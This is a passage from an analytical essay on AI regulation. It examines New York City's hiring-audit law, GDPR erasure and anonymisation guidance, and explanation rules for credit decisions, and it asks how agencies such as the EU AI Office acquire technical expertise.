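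Many of the 23 may have been right, because the city's definition is narrow. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. If an employer gives a software score 30 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a recruiter's opinion 35 per cent each, the law does not cover the software. But when the software's scores run from 0 to 100, while interviewers and recruiters give everyone between 70 and 75, the software's score determines the order of any two candidates it places at least 12 points apart.

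The definition therefore rests on the doubtful assumption that the weight an employer assigns to a score on paper matches the score's influence in practice. Automation bias is another reason to doubt this, since an interviewer who has seen the score may simply agree with it. The assumption probably did affect employers' behaviour, because they can escape the law by rewriting a procedure. It is less clear whether the city was mistaken. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the definition partly to industry lobbying, so officials may have known what they were conceding.

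### The impact ratio and what it misses

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. New York sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity that an audit reveals.

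For tools that score applicants, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this can hide differences in who gets interviewed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 500 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews the top 200. If those are 150 men and 50 women, the audit reports a ratio of 1, although the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33.

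Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be 0.64 (45/140 divided by 50/100). If all 40 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.21 (85/140 divided by 50/100). Under worst-case assumptions about the missing data, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones.

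An employer may also publish an audit based on pooled data from several companies that use the same tool, even if it contributed little of the data. If there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data instead, which in at least one case meant scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so this method gives ratios near 1 however biased the tool is. The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks good employees, so choosing candidates by coin toss would produce an excellent ratio.

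### Why so few employers published an audit

A test that is easy to pass should, if anything, encourage employers to publish their audits, so flaws in the metric do not explain why there are so few.

Legal risk is a better explanation. An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

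Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of their audits. This result is less different than it sounds, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted. Employers may still be withholding the worst results.

Weak enforcement made it safer for companies to publish nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems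 in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the hotline even told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations but declined to investigate why so few people complain. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and would profit from stricter enforcement, though their account largely agrees with the law firm's.

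Vague wording contributed too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules are also loose about where employers must post the results. A month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers. That September, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up results from only five companies.

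Some employers avoided AI hiring tools. One employer that replied to Wright and colleagues uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others stopped using them even though nobody was enforcing the law. The cost of an audit and the fear of a lawsuit are enough to explain this without a technical misconception.

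Other companies did more than the law required. Five of the first 19 audits came from software vendors, which the law does not cover, and one employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Vendors have a commercial reason to publish audits. One wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but an impact ratio cannot show that. If customers and courts come to accept such statements, New York will have repeated the pattern Edelman described.

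### Compliance work inside companies

Published audits reveal little about engineers' daily work. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed fourteen people in the EU who work in machine learning or legal compliance, in fields such as banking, health and retail. Most said they were motivated by outside pressure, including audits and the fear of fines.

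Some of their accounts resemble symbolic compliance. Teams often wrote documentation only when an audit was approaching, then found that their records contradicted one another. A compliance specialist said that after the lawyers had approved a design, teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. In one company, the data team and the lawyers each thought the other was reviewing certain procedures.

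Deletion was especially difficult. Engineers could remove a customer's record from the main table, but traces remained in old datasets and in "features", which are values calculated from the record, such as average monthly spending. They also could not reliably remove the record's influence from trained models, because retraining was too expensive or not feasible. These problems are consistent with the idea that erasure rules wrongly treat a model as a database, but poor record-keeping could explain them almost as well, since a company that has lost track of its copies cannot delete them from ordinary databases either.

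The interviewees mostly blamed deadlines, scattered systems and unsuitable software, and wanted simpler explanations of what regulators expect. This suggests that vague rules were a bigger problem than false ones. The study relies on only fourteen people's descriptions of their own work, so it cannot show how common any of this is.

The wider literature has a similar limitation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to make AI fair, safe and transparent. It found that practitioners have become more aware of these issues and their work on them has become more routine, but many still lack training and support from their employers. Of the studies it reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so this literature is much better evidence of what practitioners find hard than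 of why. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to prefer "substantive accountability over procedural compliance", which is close to Edelman's concern.

### Did explanation rules keep lenders on simpler models?

American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is easy with a scorecard and harder with a neural network. In July 2020 officials at the CFPB wrote that uncertainty about such rules might be slowing lenders' adoption of AI, though the agency had not measured this effect.

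The experience of Upstart, an online lender, shows that the duty did not rule out complex models. In 2017 the CFPB assured Upstart in a letter that its staff did not intend to take action under credit discrimination law over the company's machine learning model. Two years later the agency published results from Upstart's own tests, in which the model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. Still, Upstart had asked for the letter, so it was evidently worried about the rules.

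Lenders have other reasons to keep simple models. Readable models can be about as accurate as complex ones on tables of financial data, and they are cheaper to check and maintain. When the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 106 financial firms in 2019, two thirds already used machine learning, and the firms named old computer systems and poor data as bigger obstacles than regulation. The survey covered uses such as fraud detection as well as lending, so it is only weak evidence about credit models in particular.

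Even if the duty to give reasons held American lenders back, a technical misconception was not the cause, because the CFPB knew that some models might be unable to meet that duty. The duty also encouraged useful engineering. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax began marketing a neural network designed to produce reasons for its scores. Each input can push the score in only one direction so, for instance, an extra missed payment can never help an applicant. To find the main reasons for a low score, a lender can replace one input at a time with its best possible value and see which changes raise the score most.

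### Erasure as a substitute for correction

In Italy, a regulator's assumption can be connected more directly to what a company did. In April 2023 the data protection authority set conditions for lifting its ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI had to let people correct false information about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have it erased. OpenAI replied that correction was impossible for the time being and offered erasure, and the ban ended that month.

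The authority's fallback, erasure, was feasible if it meant that ChatGPT should stop repeating the falsehood. If the authority meant erasure from the model, the fallback was mistaken, because that is no easier than correction. OpenAI had a financial reason to choose the first reading, since blocking an answer costs far less than retraining. But cost doesn't fully explain the choice, because the order itself had suggested erasure as a substitute for correction.

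### Looking for a friendlier authority

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads its supervision. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for Europeans' data in February 2024, less than a year after the Italian ban. Many American technology companies already had their European headquarters in Ireland, for reasons that include tax, so the move was not necessarily an attempt to escape a strict regulator. The Irish authority also requested the EDPB opinion that replaced Hamburg's theses.

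Hamburg's theses were of limited use to large developers. In July 2024, the month they appeared, Meta said it would not release its next models for text and images in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Meta's lead authority is in Ireland, so a favourable paper from Hamburg could not remove that risk. It is also unclear whether Meta was responding to a technical error, because it was in a dispute over whether it could lawfully train on Europeans' posts, and withholding a product also puts pressure on lawmakers.

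### Useful results from flawed rules

New York's weak law has produced new data. Gerchick and colleagues published their 116 audits as an open dataset, along with the software they used to extract the figures. Timko and Schmidt report that the 32 companies in the city's review came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller could then use the same companies to show how poor the review had been.

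In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their auditing company built software to carry out the tests the law required and found problems with the metrics and the reliability of the data. They offer these lessons to other cities and states. The company sells such software, but its criticism of the tests is fairly credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

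Deletion rules also helped prompt research on machine unlearning, and several early papers cite the GDPR's right to erasure as a motivation. The law treated data as records in a database, which doesn't describe neural networks well, but it gave computer scientists a problem to solve, and some of their work has shown regulators which methods fail.

### How to find the cause

Company records would be the best evidence. If a team wrote in a 2018 memo that it chose k-anonymity because the Article 29 Working Party had found that k-anonymity prevents singling out, the misconception influenced the choice. Companies have a reason to keep such memos, since the EDPB does not expect them to reassess datasets they found anonymous under the 2014 opinion.

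New York may soon provide records and evidence of whether weak enforcement or the law's wording explains the lack of audits. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, and that the commissioner can subpoena documents. The law firm advises employers to inventory their automated hiring tools. If many more audits now appear while the law's text stays the same, weak enforcement was probably the main reason for their absence. If employers instead produce memos arguing that their tools fall outside the definition, the main reason was probably the wording. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

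Researchers could also compare places that share a law but have different guidance. From July to December 2024, the GDPR applied to companies across Germany, but Hamburg's data protection authority had published a paper denying that language models contain personal data. If companies in Hamburg adopted such models with fewer checks than companies elsewhere, and the difference disappeared after the EDPB's opinion, the paper probably influenced them. The comparison would be imperfect because companies in Munich could read the Hamburg paper too.

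The CFPB's withdrawal of its two circulars in 2025 is less helpful for this purpose. If lenders have since moved to more complex models, they may be responding to the missing guidance or to the lower risk of enforcement. In a cleaner test, an authority would correct a technical statement without changing the penalties. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation come close, because they drop the table that rated k-anonymity as safe against singling out. Researchers could count how many newly released datasets rely on k-anonymity alone before and after the final version appears.

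## How does technical expertise reach agencies?

An authority will correct a false statement, such as the "No" for k-anonymity, only if somebody who knows the research reads the statement and can get it changed. That person may work for the authority, sit on an expert panel, answer a consultation or lobby for a company. It matters how early they see the text and who pays them.

### Technologists on staff

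An agency's own technical staff can read a draft before anyone outside knows it exists, when errors are very easy to correct. One employee can contribute a lot, as the FTC's position on hashing shows. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and the agency's first chief technologist, explained in a 2012 blog post why hashing does not make data anonymous. In 2023 the FTC set up an Office of Technology to support investigations and advise on policy, and its staff repeated the correction in a 2024 post.

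European data protection authorities had few technical specialists when the GDPR was new. Brave's *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) counts 305 in 45 authorities, an average of about seven each. Half of the national authorities had five or fewer. Germany's federal and state authorities together had 101, Spain had 36, France 28, Ireland 21 and Denmark 8. The UK's ICO had 22 among 680 staff. About half of those 22 handled cyber incidents, which left roughly a dozen for technology policy.

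Brave makes a privacy-focused web browser and wants stricter enforcement against its larger competitors, but it counted the authorities' technical staff generously, including vacancies and people in policy or research roles. Ten of the German federal authority's 22 technical posts, for example, were vacant. The count is now more than six years old, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the numbers have grown because authorities usually publish only their total staff.

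American agencies were still recruiting technologists in 2024. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the CFPB planned to hire 25. In April 2025 the bureau's new leadership tried to dismiss nearly nine in ten of its employees, and their union fought the plan in court. By May 2025 the FTC had lost 94 people and had 1,221 left, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025) reports that the chairman wanted to reduce the staff to about 1,100. These totals include lawyers and economists, so they don't show how many technologists left. The FTC's Office of Technology remains, and the agency's *Bureau Directors* lists an acting chief technology officer.

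### Two years to fill an office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, was supposed to start work in June 2024 with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that the office had about 85 staff around the end of that year, about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act. He wanted it to have more than 200.

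The European Commission's AI Office later grew to more than 140 staff. In 2026 the Commission told the Parliament that more than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit and that most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). It was answering a question about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. The Commission added that once the office's full powers took effect that August, companies would have to give it information and, where necessary, access to their models.

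A few days before that date, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use these powers had 36 people. The two figures may count different groups. A unit of 36 has about 1.3 people for each of the 27 companies that had signed the Commission's code of practice by September 2025. Eight think tanks have since asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

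Pay is one reason the EU AI Office struggles to hire technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million. But the Commission creates some of the obstacles itself. Recruitment takes months, so candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission also faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. In September 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, though applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December.

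### What Congress lost in 1995

The United States once had a public body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose only job was to explain technology to legislators. Congress created it in 1972, and six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. For each study, OTA staff assembled a panel of outside experts and affected groups, wrote the report themselves, and sent it to outside reviewers. The staff usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

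The Office of Technology Assessment could correct a misconception before Congress wrote it into law. In 1983 it examined the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them. The study was not the only reason for the ban, but it gave legislators an assessment independent of the people who sold the tests.

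A new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 to cut spending. The office cost about $22 million a year and had published some 750 reports. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the OTA had learned to be neutral because it served both parties and many rival committees, any of which could punish it for taking sides. If he is right, Congress lost a source of expertise that opposing sides could accept, and a think tank or a company's engineers would be a poor substitute.

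In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the gap left by the OTA's closure, at Congress's request. It recommended strengthening two existing congressional agencies and adding a small advisory office instead of bringing back the OTA. One of those agencies, the Government Accountability Office, had set up a science and technology team earlier that year. None of this work measured whether American laws contained more technical errors after 1995. That would be difficult because the House also cut its committee staff by a third in 1995, and legislators were soon dealing with the internet.

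### Panels and pools of experts

Most authorities will never employ a specialist in every technique, so some keep a list of outside experts they can call on. The EDPB's Support Pool of Experts, launched in 2022, lets authorities commission an expert for a particular investigation or report. One of its reports, by the computer scientist Kris Shrishak, explains methods of machine unlearning to authorities that have to handle deletion requests. The pool can help only when an official notices that the authority lacks knowledge, so an authority that is confident it understands k-anonymity won't commission a report on it, even if it is mistaken.

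The AI Act's Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, can send the AI Office a formal alert on its own initiative if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk. An alert can prompt the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. The panel could thus correct the worst misclassifications caused by the threshold, one model at a time, if its members can learn enough about models that developers may not have described publicly.

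The European Commission also gets advice from a board of national representatives and from an Advisory Forum of industry, small companies, academics, think tanks and civil society. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) calls the forum the only formal mechanism that gives civil society a voice in carrying out the AI Act. Applications closed in September 2025, but campaigners were still asking when the forum would begin in April 2026, in a letter published by Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

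The AI Office has a separate Expert Forum on the most advanced AI. Its members come from European developers, industry, investors, research and think tanks, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. The forum deals with competitiveness, sovereignty and security, so it clearly makes sense to include investors. Campaigners can reasonably object if officials also rely on such a group to understand the technology.

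### An official reads a blog

The people who know most about a subject may not hear about a public consultation on it. In 2025, Germany's federal data protection authority held a consultation on how language models handle personal data. One of its employees had read a blog post on the subject by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines and wrote to invite a contribution. Desfontaines answered all the questions and published the answers.

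The exchange went well, but it depended on one official reading one blog. It also came after the authority had written its questions, two of which Desfontaines considered badly framed. The authority asked what percentage of the training data models memorise. Desfontaines replied that nobody can measure this for personal data, because such data has no clear definition in a huge collection of text. A small percentage can also be misleading. Desfontaines estimated that failing to protect 0.01 per cent of the people in a web-scale dataset would put half a million at risk, and some of them would suffer far more than others.

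The authority had also asked how likely it is that someone can extract personal data from a model. Desfontaines answered that attacks keep improving, so a test can show only the minimum a model has memorised. Human experts should do the testing, Desfontaines added, because automated tools check only for known patterns and developers can tune their models to pass. This advice might benefit Desfontaines, who runs a privacy consultancy, but the limits of automated tests are well documented.

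The authority later summarised 30 responses, largely as percentages. Percentages are a fair way to report opinions, but they give an expert's sound objection to a question's premise no more weight than any other answer. Showing the questions to a few specialists before publishing them would have taken little effort. The authority did understand that it needed help. In announcing the consultation, BfDI commissioner Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider said that practical insights "enable us to make better data protection recommendations".

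### A meeting before the draft

The EDPB consulted outsiders earlier in the process. On 12 December 2025, seven months before it adopted its draft guidelines on anonymisation, it held an online event with 115 participants from companies, campaign groups, universities, law firms and public bodies. Inside Privacy summarises the EDPB's report on the event, published in February 2026.

Many of the questions were legal. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether data can be anonymous for a cloud company while its customer holds the key. But several questions had technical content. Some participants asked for concrete examples of privacy-enhancing technologies they could rely on, or for advice on managing keys and resisting quantum computers. Others asked whether an authority should consider illegal attacks such as hacking. A representative of the Italian authority asked participants to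 send in examples of effective pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.

The event's influence is hard to trace. Some participants had asked the EDPB to reconsider the "singling out" criterion, and the draft narrowed it. But the Court of Justice had ruled on identifiability three months before the event, and the EDPB would have had to respond to that ruling anyway. The authorities also had their own staff and the published research to draw on. Establishing influence would require the drafts from before and after the meeting. An authority could make this much easier by publishing a short table of the technical objections it received, with its answer to each.

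### Standards bodies and borrowed staff

Laws often leave the details to technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard for high-risk systems can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. National standards organisations send engineers, lawyers and other specialists to the committees that write these standards. A standard can make a vague duty precise, and could, for instance, specify how many labels developers should check by hand before they claim that their data are free of errors "to the best extent possible".

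Members of standards committees usually donate their time, which favours companies that can spare an engineer for several years. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the members of the European committee on AI standards. This matters more when a standard determines how much members' employers must spend on safety than when everyone wants the same thing, such as a plug that fits every socket.

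Agencies can also take experts on secondment from other employers. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Seconded National Expert* (2026) advertises one-year posts in a unit that advises EU institutions on AI and whose staff have backgrounds in law, social science and statistics. Two of the ICO's technology advisers in 2020 were also on secondment. Secondees bring current knowledge quickly, but they leave at about the time they have learned how the agency works, and they may return to an employer with an interest in the agency's decisions.

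Organisations other than companies also pay for technical experts to work in government. In the United States, fellowship programmes such as TechCongress and Horizon place them with legislators and agencies. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for Horizon's fellows in Congress. Critics feared that this funding would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination.

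### AI security institutes

Governments have also set up institutes that test advanced models but have no regulatory role. Britain's AI Security Institute employed about 250 people in August 2025, 90 of them technical staff, according to Transformer. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can also pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

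Both the British and the American institutes aimed to hire people with experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had staff with a combined 50 years of such experience. These people can find out what a model does, which an authority needs when the only description available is the company's own. The EU AI Office, which unlike the British institute has a law to enforce, has too few staff.

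It would be sensible for the two bodies to share the work. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find in *Looking Ahead* that the bodies' mandates overlap, and describe four possible levels of interaction between them, from full collaboration to separation. A shared test of how easily someone can extract personal data from a model would also help data protection authorities, although neither body was set up mainly for privacy.

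### Rules that need tools nobody has

The best-known argument for bringing more technical people into government comes from Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They compared the AI Act, two American policy documents and two sets of Chinese rules with the state of research, and found that many provisions depend on methods that do not exist or do not work reliably. For example:

- American and Chinese rules call for the protection of personal data, but no robust method stops language models from revealing it under attack.
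- American and European rules require developers to report large training runs, but an authority has no technical means of detecting a run that nobody reports.
- European and American rules require tests for dangerous capabilities, but for many risks no such test existed.
- An American order encouraged the labelling of AI-generated content, but content without a watermark is hard to detect.

The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the drafters were mistaken. The American order told agencies to use "available" privacy tools "where appropriate", which doesn't assume that the tools are perfect. A duty to report training runs makes sense even if some developers cheat, just as a duty to declare income does. Some of these gaps are better described as demands that the technology can't yet meet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) argues that policymakers often lack the information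 to judge whether a policy would work.

Reuel and colleagues argue that governments lack people to close such gaps. Fewer than 1 per cent of American PhD graduates in AI went into government, according to figures from 2017, while more than 65 per cent joined companies. As an example, they cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose engineers did not fully understand the flight control software on Boeing's 737 MAX and classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer examination before two planes crashed.

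Technical expertise helps an agency only if the agency can also demand the facts. In this example, the FAA had engineers, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software. The AI Office's new right of access to models is therefore at least as important as its next round of hiring.

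### How much an agency needs to know

Some kinds of rules require more expertise than others. Guha and colleagues examined whether four that American legislators often propose (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) are technically feasible and whether agencies could administer them.

Even disclosure, which looks easiest because the company does the work, needs officials who know what to ask for and someone to check the answers. In 2020 a presidential order required US agencies merely to list their own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published a list, and the border agency at first refused to count its face recognition system as AI. About thirty Stanford students had earlier spent more than a year trying to compile such a list.

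A licence requires officials to decide in advance what a safe model is and when an updated model needs a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has experience with AI, having authorised 950 medical devices that use it by August 2024, but each device has a defined purpose and a general-purpose model does not. Slow reviews are another problem. In 2018 the FDA took a median of about ten months to review a standard drug application, and a chatbot updated monthly would change about ten times in that period.

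Guha and colleagues recommend auditing partly because it lets an agency rely on other people's expertise. They also want companies to report harmful incidents, as airlines do, so that officials learn about new problems without having to predict them. They oppose creating a single new AI regulator, because at least eight US agencies already have powers over AI and a new agency might hire away their few experts.

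Incident reports suit an agency with little technical expertise, because a wrongful arrest is easier to recognise than a flaw in a model. The case for audits is weaker, because an agency that relies on outside experts still needs enough expertise of its own to tell a good audit from a bad one. New York City's enforcement department, for example, missed most of the possible problems that state auditors found in published audits of hiring software. Guha and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by proposing an oversight body for auditors. They also suggest paying auditors from a common pool so that they don't depend on the companies they examine.

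### Lobbyists who are right

Company lobbyists are usually the best informed and the least neutral source. They meet officials, send position papers and answer consultations. They can correct errors that nobody else has noticed, and they objected early to the AI Act's demand for error-free data. But they can also present a legal preference as a technical fact. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. An engineer could confirm that such uses were possible, but it was up to legislators to decide whether the developer should therefore bear the duties for high-risk systems.

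The danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Guha and colleagues see it most clearly in licensing proposals, which large AI companies have supported and small competitors could hardly afford to comply with. Reuel and colleagues worry more about standards. Capture can also happen without pressure, if officials hear only one description of a technology and cannot test it. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) warned that institutions unable to verify technical claims can give others significant influence.

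Excluding companies would be a mistake, however. Only the developer has a model's training data, logs and unreleased versions, and an agency that refused to consult developers would have to guess about them. Hiring only people who have never worked in the industry would exclude many of the people who know how current models are built. A better safeguard is to have an independent laboratory check companies' claims, as the Commission could have done with Thorn's accuracy figure. Publishing lobbyists' technical claims would also let competitors and academics dispute them, at almost no cost to the agency.

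### Do more technologists produce more accurate guidance?

Nobody appears to have tested whether more staff would mean fewer errors, and a shortage of staff does not prove that it would. Reuel and colleagues concede that there is "little empirical evidence" on how well prepared governments are to govern AI.

The cases are mixed on whether technical staff prevent errors. The FTC was right about hashing when it had a computer scientist to explain it. Denmark's authority, which compared models to statistical reports, had only eight technical specialists in Brave's count. But Spain's had more than any other single national authority, and its list of misunderstandings still overstated what explanations can provide. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the AI Office in 2024, yet its guidelines of February 2025 called logistic regression an optimisation method. Perhaps none of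 the 27 saw that passage, or perhaps someone objected and a lawyer overruled them. Either way, an agency needs a procedure in which someone qualified checks each technical sentence and can reject it.

A proper study could collect technical statements from guidance that several agencies issued before and after hiring technologists. Specialists would then judge each statement without knowing who wrote it or when, using only the research available at the time. If hiring cut the share of false statements from 10 to 5 per cent, the study would need more than 400 statements from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more still if errors cluster in a few documents. It would also need to include similar agencies that hired no technologists for comparison, because guidance may improve as a technology becomes better understood.
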